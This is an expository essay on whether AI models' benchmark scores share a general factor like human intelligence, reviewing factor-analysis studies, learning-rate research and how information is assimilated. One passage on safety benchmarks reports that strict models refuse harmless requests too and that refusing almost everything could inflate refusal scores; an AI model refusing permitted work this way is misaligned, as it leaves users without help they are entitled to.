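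Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory (2016) resembles Thomson's, except that some processes matter much more than others. Most mental tests require people to direct their attention and hold information in mind, as well as use processes specific to the test. A person who is weak at these executive processes will do badly on many otherwise different tests. In a simple version, each test uses 25 executive processes shared by all tests and 25 processes unique to that test, which again gives a correlation of 0.5.

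All four explanations can account for the same table of correlations, so the correlations cannot show which one is right. Factor analysis starts from that table, so it would produce the same general factor whichever explanation is right. Krakauer distinguishes between psychometric g, which is a statistical summary, and psychological g, which would be a real cause of people's performance. According to Thomson's theory, mutualism and process overlap theory, psychometric g exists but psychological g does not.

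Choosing between them requires other evidence, such as whether improving one ability improves the others. Mutualism predicts that it will, while a single-cause theory predicts that it won't unless the training also affects that cause. The weak effects of chess and music lessons on other abilities are some evidence against strong mutualism. But in the example, a course that raised one ability by half a standard deviation would directly raise each of the others by only about 0.04 standard deviations, which a typical study could easily miss. Such effects might still add up over a childhood.

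A composite score can predict human performance under any of these explanations, but they differ more in what they imply about systems that aren't human. For instance, if people's abilities correlate because developing one ability in childhood helps develop the others, we have no reason to expect the same correlations in a program that didn't develop that way. We have to measure separately whether abilities correlate in AI models.

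### Early studies of AI models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) compared the scores of 29 language models, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and its competitors, on 27 tasks. Most correlations between tasks were positive, and the average correlation was 0.56.

Burnell and colleagues settled on three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together the factors accounted for 82% of the variance, and the correlations between them ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse. This suggests that changing a model can help one ability while harming another, although the models also differed in other ways.

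The sample of 29 AI models was small for an analysis of 27 tasks, and 17 of them came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere, which limited the sample's variety. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly.

Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. The correlations between their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. They had expected four narrower factors below it but found evidence for only one, which combined knowledge with reading.

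Ilić and Gignac gave two likely reasons why this general factor was stronger than the human one. First, AI benchmarks can contain thousands of questions, which would exhaust a person, and longer tests have less random error. When they looked only at the shorter tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still higher than in people. Second, the tests were fairly similar. Nine of the twelve came from one battery, MMLU, which mostly covers school and university subjects, and none tested spatial ability. A fairer comparison may be with the verbal tests in a human IQ battery, which correlate at about 0.55 to 0.60.

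Ilić and Gignac also doubted whether the general factor they had found should be called "intelligence". It might reflect achievement, meaning what the models had already learned, more than an ability to deal with new problems. Factor analysis cannot distinguish the two, because a model that has learned more of everything will also do better on every test.

### Larger and more recent studies

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index predicts models' scores on individual benchmarks well, which it could not do if the benchmarks were unrelated. A separate component analysis of the same data found that the first component explains about half the variance and has positive weights on all the benchmarks.

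The second component, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness", was barely larger than chance would produce. It gave positive weights to tasks such as operating a computer or doing simulated office work, and negative weights to understanding images and to very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Half the variance is less than we would expect from Epoch AI's other result, a median correlation of 0.73 between 17 benchmarks. If every pair had correlated at 0.73, the first component would have explained about 75% of the variance. The gap might be due to differences between the two analyses. The correlations used the models' ranks instead of their scores, and the component analysis covered a different set of benchmarks. For the component analysis, Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores from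 the five most similar models.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained about 75% of the variance in scores. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

Krakauer reports that the first component accounted for an even larger share of the variance, 90%. He assembled scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover academic knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

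| Study | Test-takers | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models | 27 tasks | 33% for the largest of three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% for the general factor |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least eight scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% for the first component |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models | 10 | 75% for the single factor |
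| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% for the first component |

The studies in the table used different tests, models and methods, so their results don't show whether AI models have become more or less general over time. A set of only five tests, such as Krakauer's, also tends to give a higher share.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible factor structures, using the answers of more than 4,000 models to individual questions from six benchmarks. They preferred a structure in which each answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to the benchmark. This structure reproduced the correlations between questions better than six unrelated factors did, but it was only slightly better at predicting answers they had held back, with an average error of 0.21 compared with 0.22. One reason for the small difference may be that the held-back questions came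 from the same six benchmarks, so a model's other answers on a benchmark already predicted these answers well.

Hardy and colleagues also found that the top of a ranking can be unreliable even when there is a strong general factor. They adjusted for differences between benchmarks, who submitted each model, and how developers tuned it. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the original, and about 90% of models stayed in the same broad part of the table near the top. But only one of the roughly forty models in the original top 1% stayed there.

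### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Newer models tend to be better at everything. This makes scores correlate across a sample that spans several years, even if abilities are unrelated among models of the same age. Suppose that release date accounts for 60% of the variance on each of five tests, and the tests have nothing else in common. Any two tests will correlate at 0.6, and the first principal component will account for 68% of the total variance.

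Krakauer tested how much of his 90% came from this trend. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the scores over time and kept only each model's distance from the line. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. After he removed the trend, the first component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variance, and the average correlation was 0.71. So the trend explained some of the correlation in his sample, but most of it remained.

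He then argues that the general factor grew strongest when all the companies were training larger models in much the same way, then weakened when they began to specialise. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance on the five benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among models from April to September 2024. On a set of four benchmarks, he reports a further fall to 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards.

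The last figure comes from four models, far too few to rule out chance. In Krakauer's parallel analysis of seven models and four benchmarks, the first component explained 64% or more of the variance in one in twenty shuffled data sets, although shuffling had removed any real correlation. With only four models, chance would produce shares that high more often. Krakauer acknowledges that he cannot confirm the change statistically, but the paper's abstract reports the 64% without that warning.

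His evidence for a second factor in the same period is equally weak. He reports a second component with a variance of 1.88, above the usual cut-off of 1, but that figure is impossibly high for four standardised tests. The component variances must add up to 4, and the first component accounts for 64% of that, or 2.56, which leaves at most 1.44 for the second. The reported figure appears to use a different scale, and the corrected value is about 1.41. No second component passed parallel analysis in any of the larger groups he tested.

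The earlier fall from 92% to 77% has more support, but it comes from comparing two groups of seven models. The shares correspond to average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. For a single pair of benchmarks, a difference that large is less than one standard error with groups of this size, so it could easily be due to chance. Averaging over ten pairs reduces the uncertainty less than averaging ten independent correlations would, because all ten correlations in each group come from the same seven models.

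The fall, if it is real, may be due to higher scores rather than specialisation. The average score rose from 59% in the first group to 80% in the second. When models approach the top of a test, their scores have less room to differ, and correlations with other tests tend to fall. Krakauer notes that a test on which every model does well becomes useless for factor analysis, but he attributes the fall to differences in how companies built their models. Researchers would need harder tests of the same abilities to separate the two explanations.

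Krakauer also argues for specialisation based on the correlations that remain after removing the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off in which models gain in one area and lose in another.

The average doesn't support that reading, because the method would produce a similar value anyway. His five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, so removing the first component is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. A model's five remaining scores must then add up to about zero. If they all have a variance of 1, the variance of their sum is 5 + 20r, where r is their average correlation. Setting this to zero gives an r of −0.25. Subtracting each person's average from their marks would produce the same pattern, even if no subject interfered with another.

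After he removed the first component, competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and programming, which may mean that each pair depends on similar abilities. Before he removed it, all ten correlations were positive, whether or not he also removed the time trend, so a model that was better than others of its age at one benchmark was usually better at the rest too.

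### Related models, size and shared data

Even after removing the effect of release dates, AI scores might rise together because many models are closely related. Most people who upload a model to a public site have adjusted someone else's model or merged several, rather than training one from scratch. A sample made up of a hundred variants of one strong model and a hundred of one weak model is in some respects closer to two test-takers than to 200.

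This can make an estimate seem much more precise than it is. Ilić and Gignac reduced the problem by removing models with similar scores and similar names, though related models can have different names. Their results were similar in two larger, less strictly filtered samples. Hardy and colleagues allowed for differences between the people or groups who submitted models, but could not observe every difference in training.

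Size is a further complication because larger models, meaning those with more numerical weights, usually do better on most tests. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies largely reflects size and is not an ability in its own right. He analysed the scores of 4,395 AI models on 19 kinds of reasoning problem, using a statistical model in which size influences several separate abilities. The dominant factor disappeared, and his approach predicted scores on a new kind of problem better than an existing method that uses principal components.

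Kearns's result shows that one can describe the scores well without a separate general factor if one includes model size. Larger models might still have a general ability. Among children aged two to ten, vocabulary, arithmetic and memory correlate because older children are better at all three. Adjusting for age would remove much of the correlation, but age might affect all three through something general, such as attention. Likewise, size might improve a general ability that helps with every problem, or it might improve many separate abilities at once. Kearns says that his statistical model does not support conclusions about cause and effect.

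AI models from different companies also learn from many of the same websites and textbooks, so they may have similar strengths. Some models may have been trained on benchmark questions, and training data that includes questions from one benchmark may well include questions from others. A model trained on such data would do better on several tests without being better at the abilities the tests are supposed to measure.

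Hardy and colleagues found that, even under the best structure, some pairs of answers went together more often than the factors predicted, a sign of unexplained overlap between questions. Some of the more flexible structures also fitted well after the researchers randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks. So a benchmark's name is an incomplete guide to what its questions have in common, and a company that averages six benchmarks may have fewer than six independent measurements.

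### How the choice of tests affects the result

A narrow set of tests usually produces a strong general factor, because similar tests correlate. When Krakauer added a harder knowledge test to his five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 62%. Adding the test also cut his sample from 19 models to nine, so the new test may not be the only reason for the drop. In his data, programming and the harder knowledge test correlated at only 0.04.

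Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests to look for abilities that standard benchmarks might miss. One was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a visual pattern. Psychologists often treat it as one of the best single measures of human reasoning. Among the models tested, scores on the image version correlated at just 0.09 with average performance on standard benchmarks.

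Visual reasoning looks like an ability that the general factor doesn't cover, but the comparison included at most ten models. With ten, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The models' average across all three psychological tests did correlate strongly with the standard benchmarks, at 0.86. A factor from text benchmarks may therefore not extend to visual reasoning, but this needs testing on many more models.

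Tests of safe behaviour provide clearer evidence, because scores on some of them are negatively correlated. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) estimated each model's performance on eight safety benchmarks and ran a factor analysis on 134 models. Some of the benchmarks reward a model for refusing harmful requests, while another rewards it for answering harmless requests that look dangerous.

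Models that did well on two of the refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on the benchmark of harmless requests, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Strict models refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose three factors, which accounted for 77% of the variance, though they say the data do not clearly support three over two.

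A single factor accounted for 47% of the variance, a share close to Epoch AI's and within the usual human range, but it fitted the data badly. The share of variance alone therefore doesn't show that one score is a good summary. The tests also need to correlate positively. If two tests correlate at −0.7, their total correlates at only 0.39 with each. A company could raise a model's average over several refusal tests by making it refuse almost everything, even though users would find it less useful.

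These benchmarks measure how models tend to behave as well as what they can do, so negative correlations between scores don't imply negative correlations between abilities. They do show that factor analysis won't automatically find a positive manifold in AI data. Hardy and colleagues found a possible example of a negative relationship between measures closer to ability. After they adjusted for the general factor, some of the tuning choices associated with better instruction-following were also associated with worse performance on a test of reasoning about stories and similar material.

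### What a strong general factor leaves open

A correlation between two abilities shows whether systems that are better at one tend to be better at the other, not how good they are at either. Suppose three models score 20, 50 and 80 on arithmetic, and 5, 10 and 15 on planning. The scores are perfectly correlated, so a single factor accounts for all the variance. If a typical person scores 30 on arithmetic and 90 on planning, the best model is far better than that person at arithmetic and far worse at planning.

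A general factor can therefore coexist with a jagged profile, in which a system is far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others. If every model scores zero on a test, or every model gets full marks, the scores have no variance, so researchers can't calculate the test's correlation with anything and have to leave it out. An ability that all people have and all current models lack would therefore not appear in the analysis.

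Ilić and Gignac start from a proposal that artificial general intelligence should be defined by a pattern of positive correlations between abilities, as general intelligence is in research on people, rather than by a human level of performance. By that definition, a group of weak models could display general intelligence. Most people who ask whether AI has reached general intelligence mean something else, and a factor analysis cannot answer their question without a separate comparison with human scores.

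### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

The studies don't show which of Epoch AI's two worlds explains the correlations. In the deep world, they come from a single underlying ability, which resembles Spearman's explanation of human scores. The contingent world, in which developers work on each ability separately, has no close equivalent in people, because nobody designs a person's whole set of abilities for sale.

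Epoch AI considers the Claude component slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and operating software, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If a single ability determined performance on every task, work on coding should have improved mathematics just as much. Epoch AI gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data. That spending would make less sense if improvements on one task readily carried over to others, although developers might buy specialised data because it also helps with other tasks.

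The link between size and the general factor is some evidence for the deep world. Making a model larger does not target any particular subject, but Hardy and colleagues found that larger models had higher general factor scores, even after controlling for tuning and for who submitted the model. Earlier language models also learned many tasks from predicting ordinary text, without separate training for each. But developers often train larger models on more text, which contains examples of many tasks, so a larger model might improve at all of them by learning each one separately.

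Both views may be partly right. General training could improve many abilities together, while later training on particular tasks improves only some of them. This would produce a strong first component and a weaker one that reflects each company's priorities, which is roughly what Epoch AI found.

Epoch AI suggests testing the models on an unusual task that they have not seen in training. In a deep world, scores on the new test should correlate strongly with the general factor from the start, while in a contingent world the correlation should be much weaker at first and rise only after developers start training for the task. Tracking scores for a year or two after the test is published would therefore be more informative than a single set of results.

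Companies rarely disclose all their training data, so outsiders cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Tests also attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, so well-known benchmarks may not be typical of new tasks. The training experiments described earlier avoid some of these problems because they test for transfer directly.

If the deep explanation is right, work on a few subjects could improve future models' performance on tasks that no developer has considered. If the contingent explanation is right, scores can still rise on every benchmark, but only if developers keep investing in each improvement separately. A high composite score would then be weak evidence of ability on tasks outside the training data.

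## Systems whose parts learn at different rates

A test score describes what a system can do when it is tested. If abilities improve at different speeds, two systems with equal scores today may have very different scores after more training. Two systems with the same average score may also differ greatly in what they can do now.

### What a learning rate measures

A learning curve plots performance against the amount of data, practice or time, and the learning rate is the curve's slope. *Twelve Tips for using Learning Curves in Health Professions Education Research* recommends making the slope the main result of a study wherever possible. A single test at the end of a course shows how much students have achieved, but not how much effort it took.

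The slope depends on the task, since the same child may learn new words quickly and long division slowly. It also depends on the starting point. A learner who starts with a 100% error rate and halves it every 100 examples gains 50 percentage points of accuracy from the first 100 examples, 25 from the second 100 and 12.5 from the third. The slope keeps falling, although the learner is as good at learning as before. The halving time is a better summary of this learner because it stays at 100 examples.

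The choice of unit can change which learner counts as faster. If two students each need seven exercises to master a skill, they learn equally fast per exercise. But if one spends two minutes on each exercise and the other spends six, the first learns three times as fast per hour. Similarly, a large AI model may need fewer examples than a small one but more computation for each example.

The scale used to measure performance also matters. Going from 50% to 60% correct is a larger gain in percentage points than going from 90% to 95%, but it cuts errors by a fifth rather than by half.

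### Two learners with the same average

Suppose a system has three parts that halve their error every 10, 100 and 1,000 units of data, respectively. Each part starts with an error of 100% and receives the same amount of data. After n units, a part with halving time h has an accuracy of 1 − 2^(−n/h). A second system has three parts that all halve their error every 94 units.

| Units of data | Accuracy of the uneven system's three parts | Average, uneven system | Average, uniform system | All three parts succeed, uneven system | All three parts succeed, uniform system |
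|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50%, 7%, 1% | 19% | 7% | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 99.9%, 50%, 7% | 52% | 52% | 3% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 100%, 99.9%, 50% | 83% | 99.9% | 50% | 99.8% |

After 100 units the two averages are the same. But on a job that requires all three parts to work, the uniform system succeeds 14% of the time and the uneven one 3%. These figures come from multiplying the three accuracies, which assumes that the parts fail independently. If their failures overlapped as much as possible, each system would succeed as often as its weakest part, which is 52% of the time for the uniform system and 7% for the uneven one.

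The two systems differ even more in how much data they need to do the job 90% of the time. The uniform system needs about 460 units in total, while the uneven system needs about 3,300. The average at 100 units does not show this difference, and the trend up to that point is misleading because the uneven system was well ahead after 10 units.

The uneven system also has no single learning rate. Its average error halves in the first 85 units, halves again after another 400, and halves a third time after another 930. The fast part produces most of the early improvement, but once it is nearly perfect, further progress depends on the slower parts. Someone who extrapolated from the first halving would expect an average error of about 0.03% after 1,000 units, but it is 17%.

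Uneven learning can be an advantage when any one of the three parts could do the job alone. After 100 units, the uneven system would then succeed 99.95% of the time, and the uniform system 89%. A company with several specialised programs may be in this position if it can send each request to the program that handles it best. A single task that requires reading, calculation and planning is closer to the first case.

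Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, argues that human intelligence depends on many specialised parts that need one another, much as a person without a heart stops working altogether rather than working less efficiently. He explains that natural selection tends to make all the parts of a complex organ universal in a species, because the organ would otherwise rarely be complete. If five independent genes were each needed for an eye, and each occurred in 20% of a population, only one individual in 3,125 would have a complete eye. We can therefore usually assume that a person has the basic mental equipment for everyday tasks, but we can't assume this about a program whose developers trained its abilities separately.

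### Is there one ability to learn?

People might still differ in a general ability to learn, so that someone who learns one thing quickly also learns most other things quickly. Psychologists have often assumed that intelligence tests measure this ability, though Gagne (1967), in *Learning and Individual Differences*, points out that measured intelligence is "learning ability" only by an arbitrary definition.

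The psychologist Herbert Woodrow argued in *The Ability to Learn* (1946) that there is no single ability to learn. The people who improved most with practice on one task were not reliably the ones who improved most on another, and intelligence scores did not predict well who would improve.

Low correlations between gains are weaker evidence against a general ability to learn than they first appear, because improvement is hard to measure. Suppose tests before and after practice each have a reliability of 0.9, meaning that 90% of the variance in scores reflects real differences between people, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8. If both tests have the same variance and independent errors, the reliability of the gain is only (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8), or 0.5. Measured gains on two such tasks would then correlate at only 0.5 even if the true gains correlated perfectly. People who start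 near the top of a test also have little room to improve their scores.

More recent studies follow each student through many attempts instead of subtracting one score from another. In 2023 Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues analysed 1.3 million attempts by nearly 7,000 students on 27 sets of data from tutoring programs, online courses and educational games. They measured performance in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The model they used is:

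log-odds of a correct answer = (θ + θᵢ + βₖ) + (δ + δᵢ + γₖ) × T

- **T** is the number of times the student has already practised the skill.
- **θ** is the typical starting level. θᵢ adjusts it for student i and βₖ for skill k.
- **δ** is the typical learning rate. δᵢ adjusts it for the student and γₖ for the skill.

*Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. A typical student began at about 65% correct and gained 0.09 log-odds per attempt, reaching 80% after about seven attempts. Starting levels varied a lot: a student at the 25th percentile needed about 13 attempts to reach 80%, and one at the 75th percentile needed about four. Learning rates varied much less, so a student at the 25th percentile for learning rate needed about eight attempts and one at the 75th needed about seven. The gap in learning rate between the 25th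 and 75th percentiles was 0.018 log-odds per attempt across students and 0.132 across skills, about seven times as large.

Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali's *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* reports a similar pattern among more than 15,000 students using a mathematics tutoring program. The typical learning rate ranged from 0.16 log-odds per attempt on one topic to 0.48 on another, but the gap between students at the two percentiles was below 0.12 on all six topics. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports nearly parallel learning curves for general chemistry students who started at very different levels. People may also be alike in how fast they learn without conscious effort. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* repeatedly measured how fast people picked up sequences of movements and found nobody who was consistently faster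 than others, although the same participants differed in processing speed and working memory.

### How similar are students' learning rates?

The claim that students learn at similar rates needs qualifying because, as Skycak points out in *Critique of Paper*, the students had received some instruction before their first recorded attempt. He compares two students using figures from the original paper. One starts at 75% correct and reaches 80% after three or four questions, and the other starts at 55% and reaches 80% after 13. Their rates are 0.08 and 0.09 log-odds per question, so the model treats them as about equally fast. But the first student may have started higher because they learned more from the earlier instruction, in which case the model counts fast learning as prior knowledge.

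Skycak also calculates that, measured in log-odds, students at the 75th percentile learn about twice as fast as those at the 25th. He thinks these rates are too different to call similar. Lee and colleagues' medians imply a ratio closer to 1.2, if the gap is centred on the typical rate. Skycak's objection about instruction is more serious because it would apply even if every student improved at the same rate during practice.

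Another limitation, which Kung notes in *The Mathematics of Growth Mindset*, is that the horizontal axis counts attempts, not time. Two students with identical curves can learn at very different speeds per hour if one works through the questions faster. Kung thinks this may be why some students in his classes seemed so much quicker than others.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the result depends on which attempts the researchers include. They refitted the same model to 26 of the 27 data sets. When they kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in learning rates rose in 18 of the 20 usable data sets, by a median of 118% across all 20. The spread in starting levels hardly changed. In all nine data sets where they compared short and long practice sequences, the spread in learning rates was larger among the short ones, by a median of 233%.

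One likely reason is that learning slows down with practice but the model fits a straight line, so a line through the first few attempts will be steeper than a line through a hundred. Many tutoring programs also move students on once they have mastered a skill, so fast learners contribute fewer attempts. In one data set, 16% of the practice sequences supplied 80% of the attempts, so these long sequences had most of the influence on the result. The finding that learning rates vary little between students is therefore less certain than the finding that starting levels vary a lot.

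Woodrow's finding that people's learning varied from task to task is compatible with Koedinger's finding that people learn at much the same rate. If people barely differ in their overall rate of learning, that rate will do little to make the same people gain more on every task, so gains on separate tasks should correlate only weakly.

Koedinger's model would also miss the unevenness that Woodrow described, because it gives each student a single adjustment, δᵢ, which applies to every skill in the data set. Suppose one student gains 0.15 log-odds per attempt on fractions and 0.05 on areas, and another student does the reverse. Both average 0.10, so the model would give them the same δᵢ. A small spread in δᵢ therefore doesn't show that each person learns everything at the same relative speed, since we would also see a small spread if people's fast and slow subjects roughly cancelled out.

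### AI progress in different fields

The best-known measure of AI models' progress over time is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model should complete half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses mostly tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons themselves differed greatly in length. It expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

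Similar trends need not produce a balanced system. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months in two fields, and is now 16 hours in the first and 15 minutes in the second. The first is 64 times as long, or six doublings ahead, so the second field will always be two years behind. After another year the horizons will be 128 hours and 2 hours. The ratio is the same, but the difference has grown from under 16 hours to 126. The second field still limits performance on jobs that need both abilities.

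Epoch AI gives an example of how widely AI abilities can vary between tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, people scored about 73% and took a median of 112 seconds per task, while the best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40%. Yet AI systems could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

Each point in METR's trend is a different model, as in Krakauer's benchmark data, and the models differ in size, training data and design. The trend therefore shows how fast developers have produced better models, not how fast a single system learns. That pace depends partly on which fields developers chose to work on. METR also warns that its tasks are tidier than most real work and that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

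### Knowledge and reasoning

Experiments with models of different sizes control for more of these differences. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 40 million and 8 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts). The computation needed for training is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens of text. With a fixed amount of computation, doubling the size of the model therefore halves the amount of text it can learn from.

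They found that the best way to divide the budget between parameters and training text depends on the skill. Answering factual questions benefited more from extra parameters, while writing code benefited more from extra text. One possible cause was that the original training data contained much more factual material than code. But when the researchers varied the mixture, factual questions still needed more parameters than code did, even when the share of relevant data was the same. They suggest that facts are harder to compress, so a model needs more parameters to store them.

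So a developer partly decides which of a model's abilities will improve fastest. Developers usually choose a model's size by its performance on a sample of text, and this measure works like a composite score. In these experiments, changing the sample altered the best size by more than 30% at the smallest budget and by more than 10% at the three largest. The weights in a composite can therefore affect which model a developer builds as well as how that model ranks.

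Other studies compare finished models. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that knowledge recall kept improving as models got larger, while the benefit from further reasoning rose mainly between about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and little after that. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), scores on facts stored in the model rose about twice as steeply with the logarithm of model size as scores on language skills.

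*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite, that knowledge does not improve with scale the way procedural abilities do. It suggests that studies might disagree partly because a larger model may assign higher probabilities to correct answers without choosing them more often. Roberts and colleagues measured those probabilities, so their results do not directly conflict with a finding that accuracy does not improve with scale. But this can't explain every difference, and the studies also used different models and tests. Their results all indicate that knowledge and other abilities need not improve together, but differ on which improves faster.

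Even within one ability, some aspects can improve without others. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested a family of models on arithmetic and algorithmic problems of increasing size. Larger models could solve larger problems, though with diminishing returns, but they did not systematically use less text to reach a correct answer. How much progress a test shows therefore depends on whether it counts correct answers or measures efficiency.

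A model that can do a task in one language can also fail at it in another. *ADAGE* (2026) tested analogies in several languages. A Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters scored 86% in Japanese and 70% in Arabic, but 41% in Amharic. Smaller Gemma models did worse in Arabic, and the smallest did no better than chance. In Amharic, nearly all models scored close to chance regardless of size, which *ADAGE* attributes to poor knowledge of the language rather than poor reasoning. This resembles the uneven system in the example, where improving a fast-learning part adds little when a slow-learning part makes the whole task fail.

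### When rates cannot be compared

We can't put these results on one scale. Koedinger measured log-odds per attempt, METR tracks time horizons in hours of human work by model release date, and several of the other studies plot test scores against model size. We can't convert a gain of 0.09 log-odds per exercise into a doubling of the time horizon, for example.

This problem predates AI. Thorndike's 1921 textbook on the psychology of learning had a heading for whether gains by different people and in different functions are commensurable, meaning measurable in the same units. Test scores may not be commensurable even when they are all percentages. A ten-point gain on an easy vocabulary test represents a very different amount of learning from a ten-point gain on a test of unsolved research problems.

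Task lengths, as METR measures them, also don't simply add up. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore hasn't learned twice as much as one with a one-hour horizon. A slope against model size compares different models, so it isn't strictly a learning rate, especially if the larger models also learned from more text.

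Ratios of rates are still meaningful within a study that uses one unit throughout. One example is the sevenfold difference between the spread among skills and the spread among students. Researchers can also compare how much data each part needs to reach a level that matters for a particular job. For people and programs, the natural unit is the number of examples needed, or sample efficiency, though researchers still have to decide what counts as an example.

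### How shared parts and tools can even out the rates

In the three-part example, each part learned alone. If the parts share a component, such as the ability to read instructions, improving it will help all of them. Suppose the shared component halves each part's error one extra time every 200 units. This modest amount of sharing helps the slowest part most, cutting its halving time from 1,000 units to 167, while the fastest part's barely changes, from 10 to 9.5. After 1,000 units, the system does the three-part job 98% of the time instead of 50%.

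The training experiments described earlier suggest that some of an AI model's abilities share parts, since training on code alone could also improve mathematics. But training on some subjects didn't improve performance in others, and sometimes made it worse, which would widen the differences in learning rates. These experiments measured gains after training on whole subjects, so they don't show how many examples from one subject could replace one example from another.

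A developer can also replace a slow part with an outside tool. If the slowest part of the uneven system is arithmetic, and a calculator gets the arithmetic right 95% of the time after allowing for typing errors, the system's success rate after 100 units rises from 3% to 47%, and the middle part becomes the main limit. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* reports a real case in which a very small model, with 135 million parameters, scored 0.23 on facts it had to recall and 0.58 on facts supplied from outside.

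Tools don't help a system that cannot use them. *CultureForest* (2026), which tested reasoning about cultural norms, found that models with 0.8 or 2 billion parameters did hardly any better with the relevant knowledge than without it. Only models with about 4 billion parameters or more clearly benefited. A search engine would likewise do little for a model that cannot read the language of the results or doesn't recognise when it needs to search. A tester also has to state whether a score is for the model alone or for the model with its tools, because the part that learns slowest in one may be among the fastest to learn in the other.

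## What it means to assimilate information

To assimilate information, a learner has to take it in, keep it, connect it with what it already knows and be able to use it on new questions. Someone who reads a page and forgets it hasn't assimilated it, and neither has someone who remembers every word without seeing what follows from it. A learning curve shows how much performance improved, but not what happened to the information the learner received.

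### Four stages

Suppose a delivery driver reads a notice that the town's only bridge will close for a year.

| Stage | What the driver does | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Reads the notice | How much information arrives, and how fast |
| Retention | Remembers a month later that the bridge is closed | How much the learner can recall or recognise after a delay, compared with someone who never saw the material |
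| Integration | Realises that the hospital is now a long drive from the depot, though the notice didn't mention the hospital | The gain on unseen questions that depend on the new material without repeating it |
| Use | Plans a faster round | The improvement on a new task, compared with a similar learner who lacked the material |

Integration is the hardest of these to measure. Suppose drivers score 20% on questions about journey times before they read the notice and 65% a week later. Other drivers, who read something unrelated, go from 20% to 25%, perhaps because they have seen similar questions before. Subtracting those 5 points leaves a gain of 40 percentage points from the notice. Drivers who take the test with the notice in front of them score 85%, a gain of 60 points after the same subtraction. So a week after reading the notice, drivers had two thirds of the gain it made possible.

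The comparison with an open notice matters because a driver can fail for reasons other than not having assimilated it. A driver who can't work out the journey to the hospital even while looking at the notice has poor local knowledge or poor reasoning. A driver who has forgotten the notice will also fail, so testers should check separately that drivers remember it.

Use can fail even when integration succeeds. A driver may answer every question correctly and still head for the bridge out of habit.

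Some learners skip a stage. For example, a chatbot can use a contract in its context window without retaining it, and a person may completely forget an article but keep the opinion it led them to.

### Two established meanings of "assimilation"

Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who studied how children's thinking develops, used "assimilation" more narrowly to mean fitting a new experience into an existing schema, a mental pattern for dealing with things of a certain kind. He called it accommodation when the schema itself changes. A child who thinks anything that swims in the sea is a fish will assimilate a whale as a large fish. After learning that whales breathe air and nurse their young, the child may accommodate by separating sea mammals from fish.

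The four stages cover both of Piaget's processes, and accommodation often produces more integration. If a child learns that whales breathe air and forms a category of sea mammals, they can work out that dolphins must come up to breathe too. They would learn nothing about dolphins if they only added "whales breathe air" as an odd fact about one fish.

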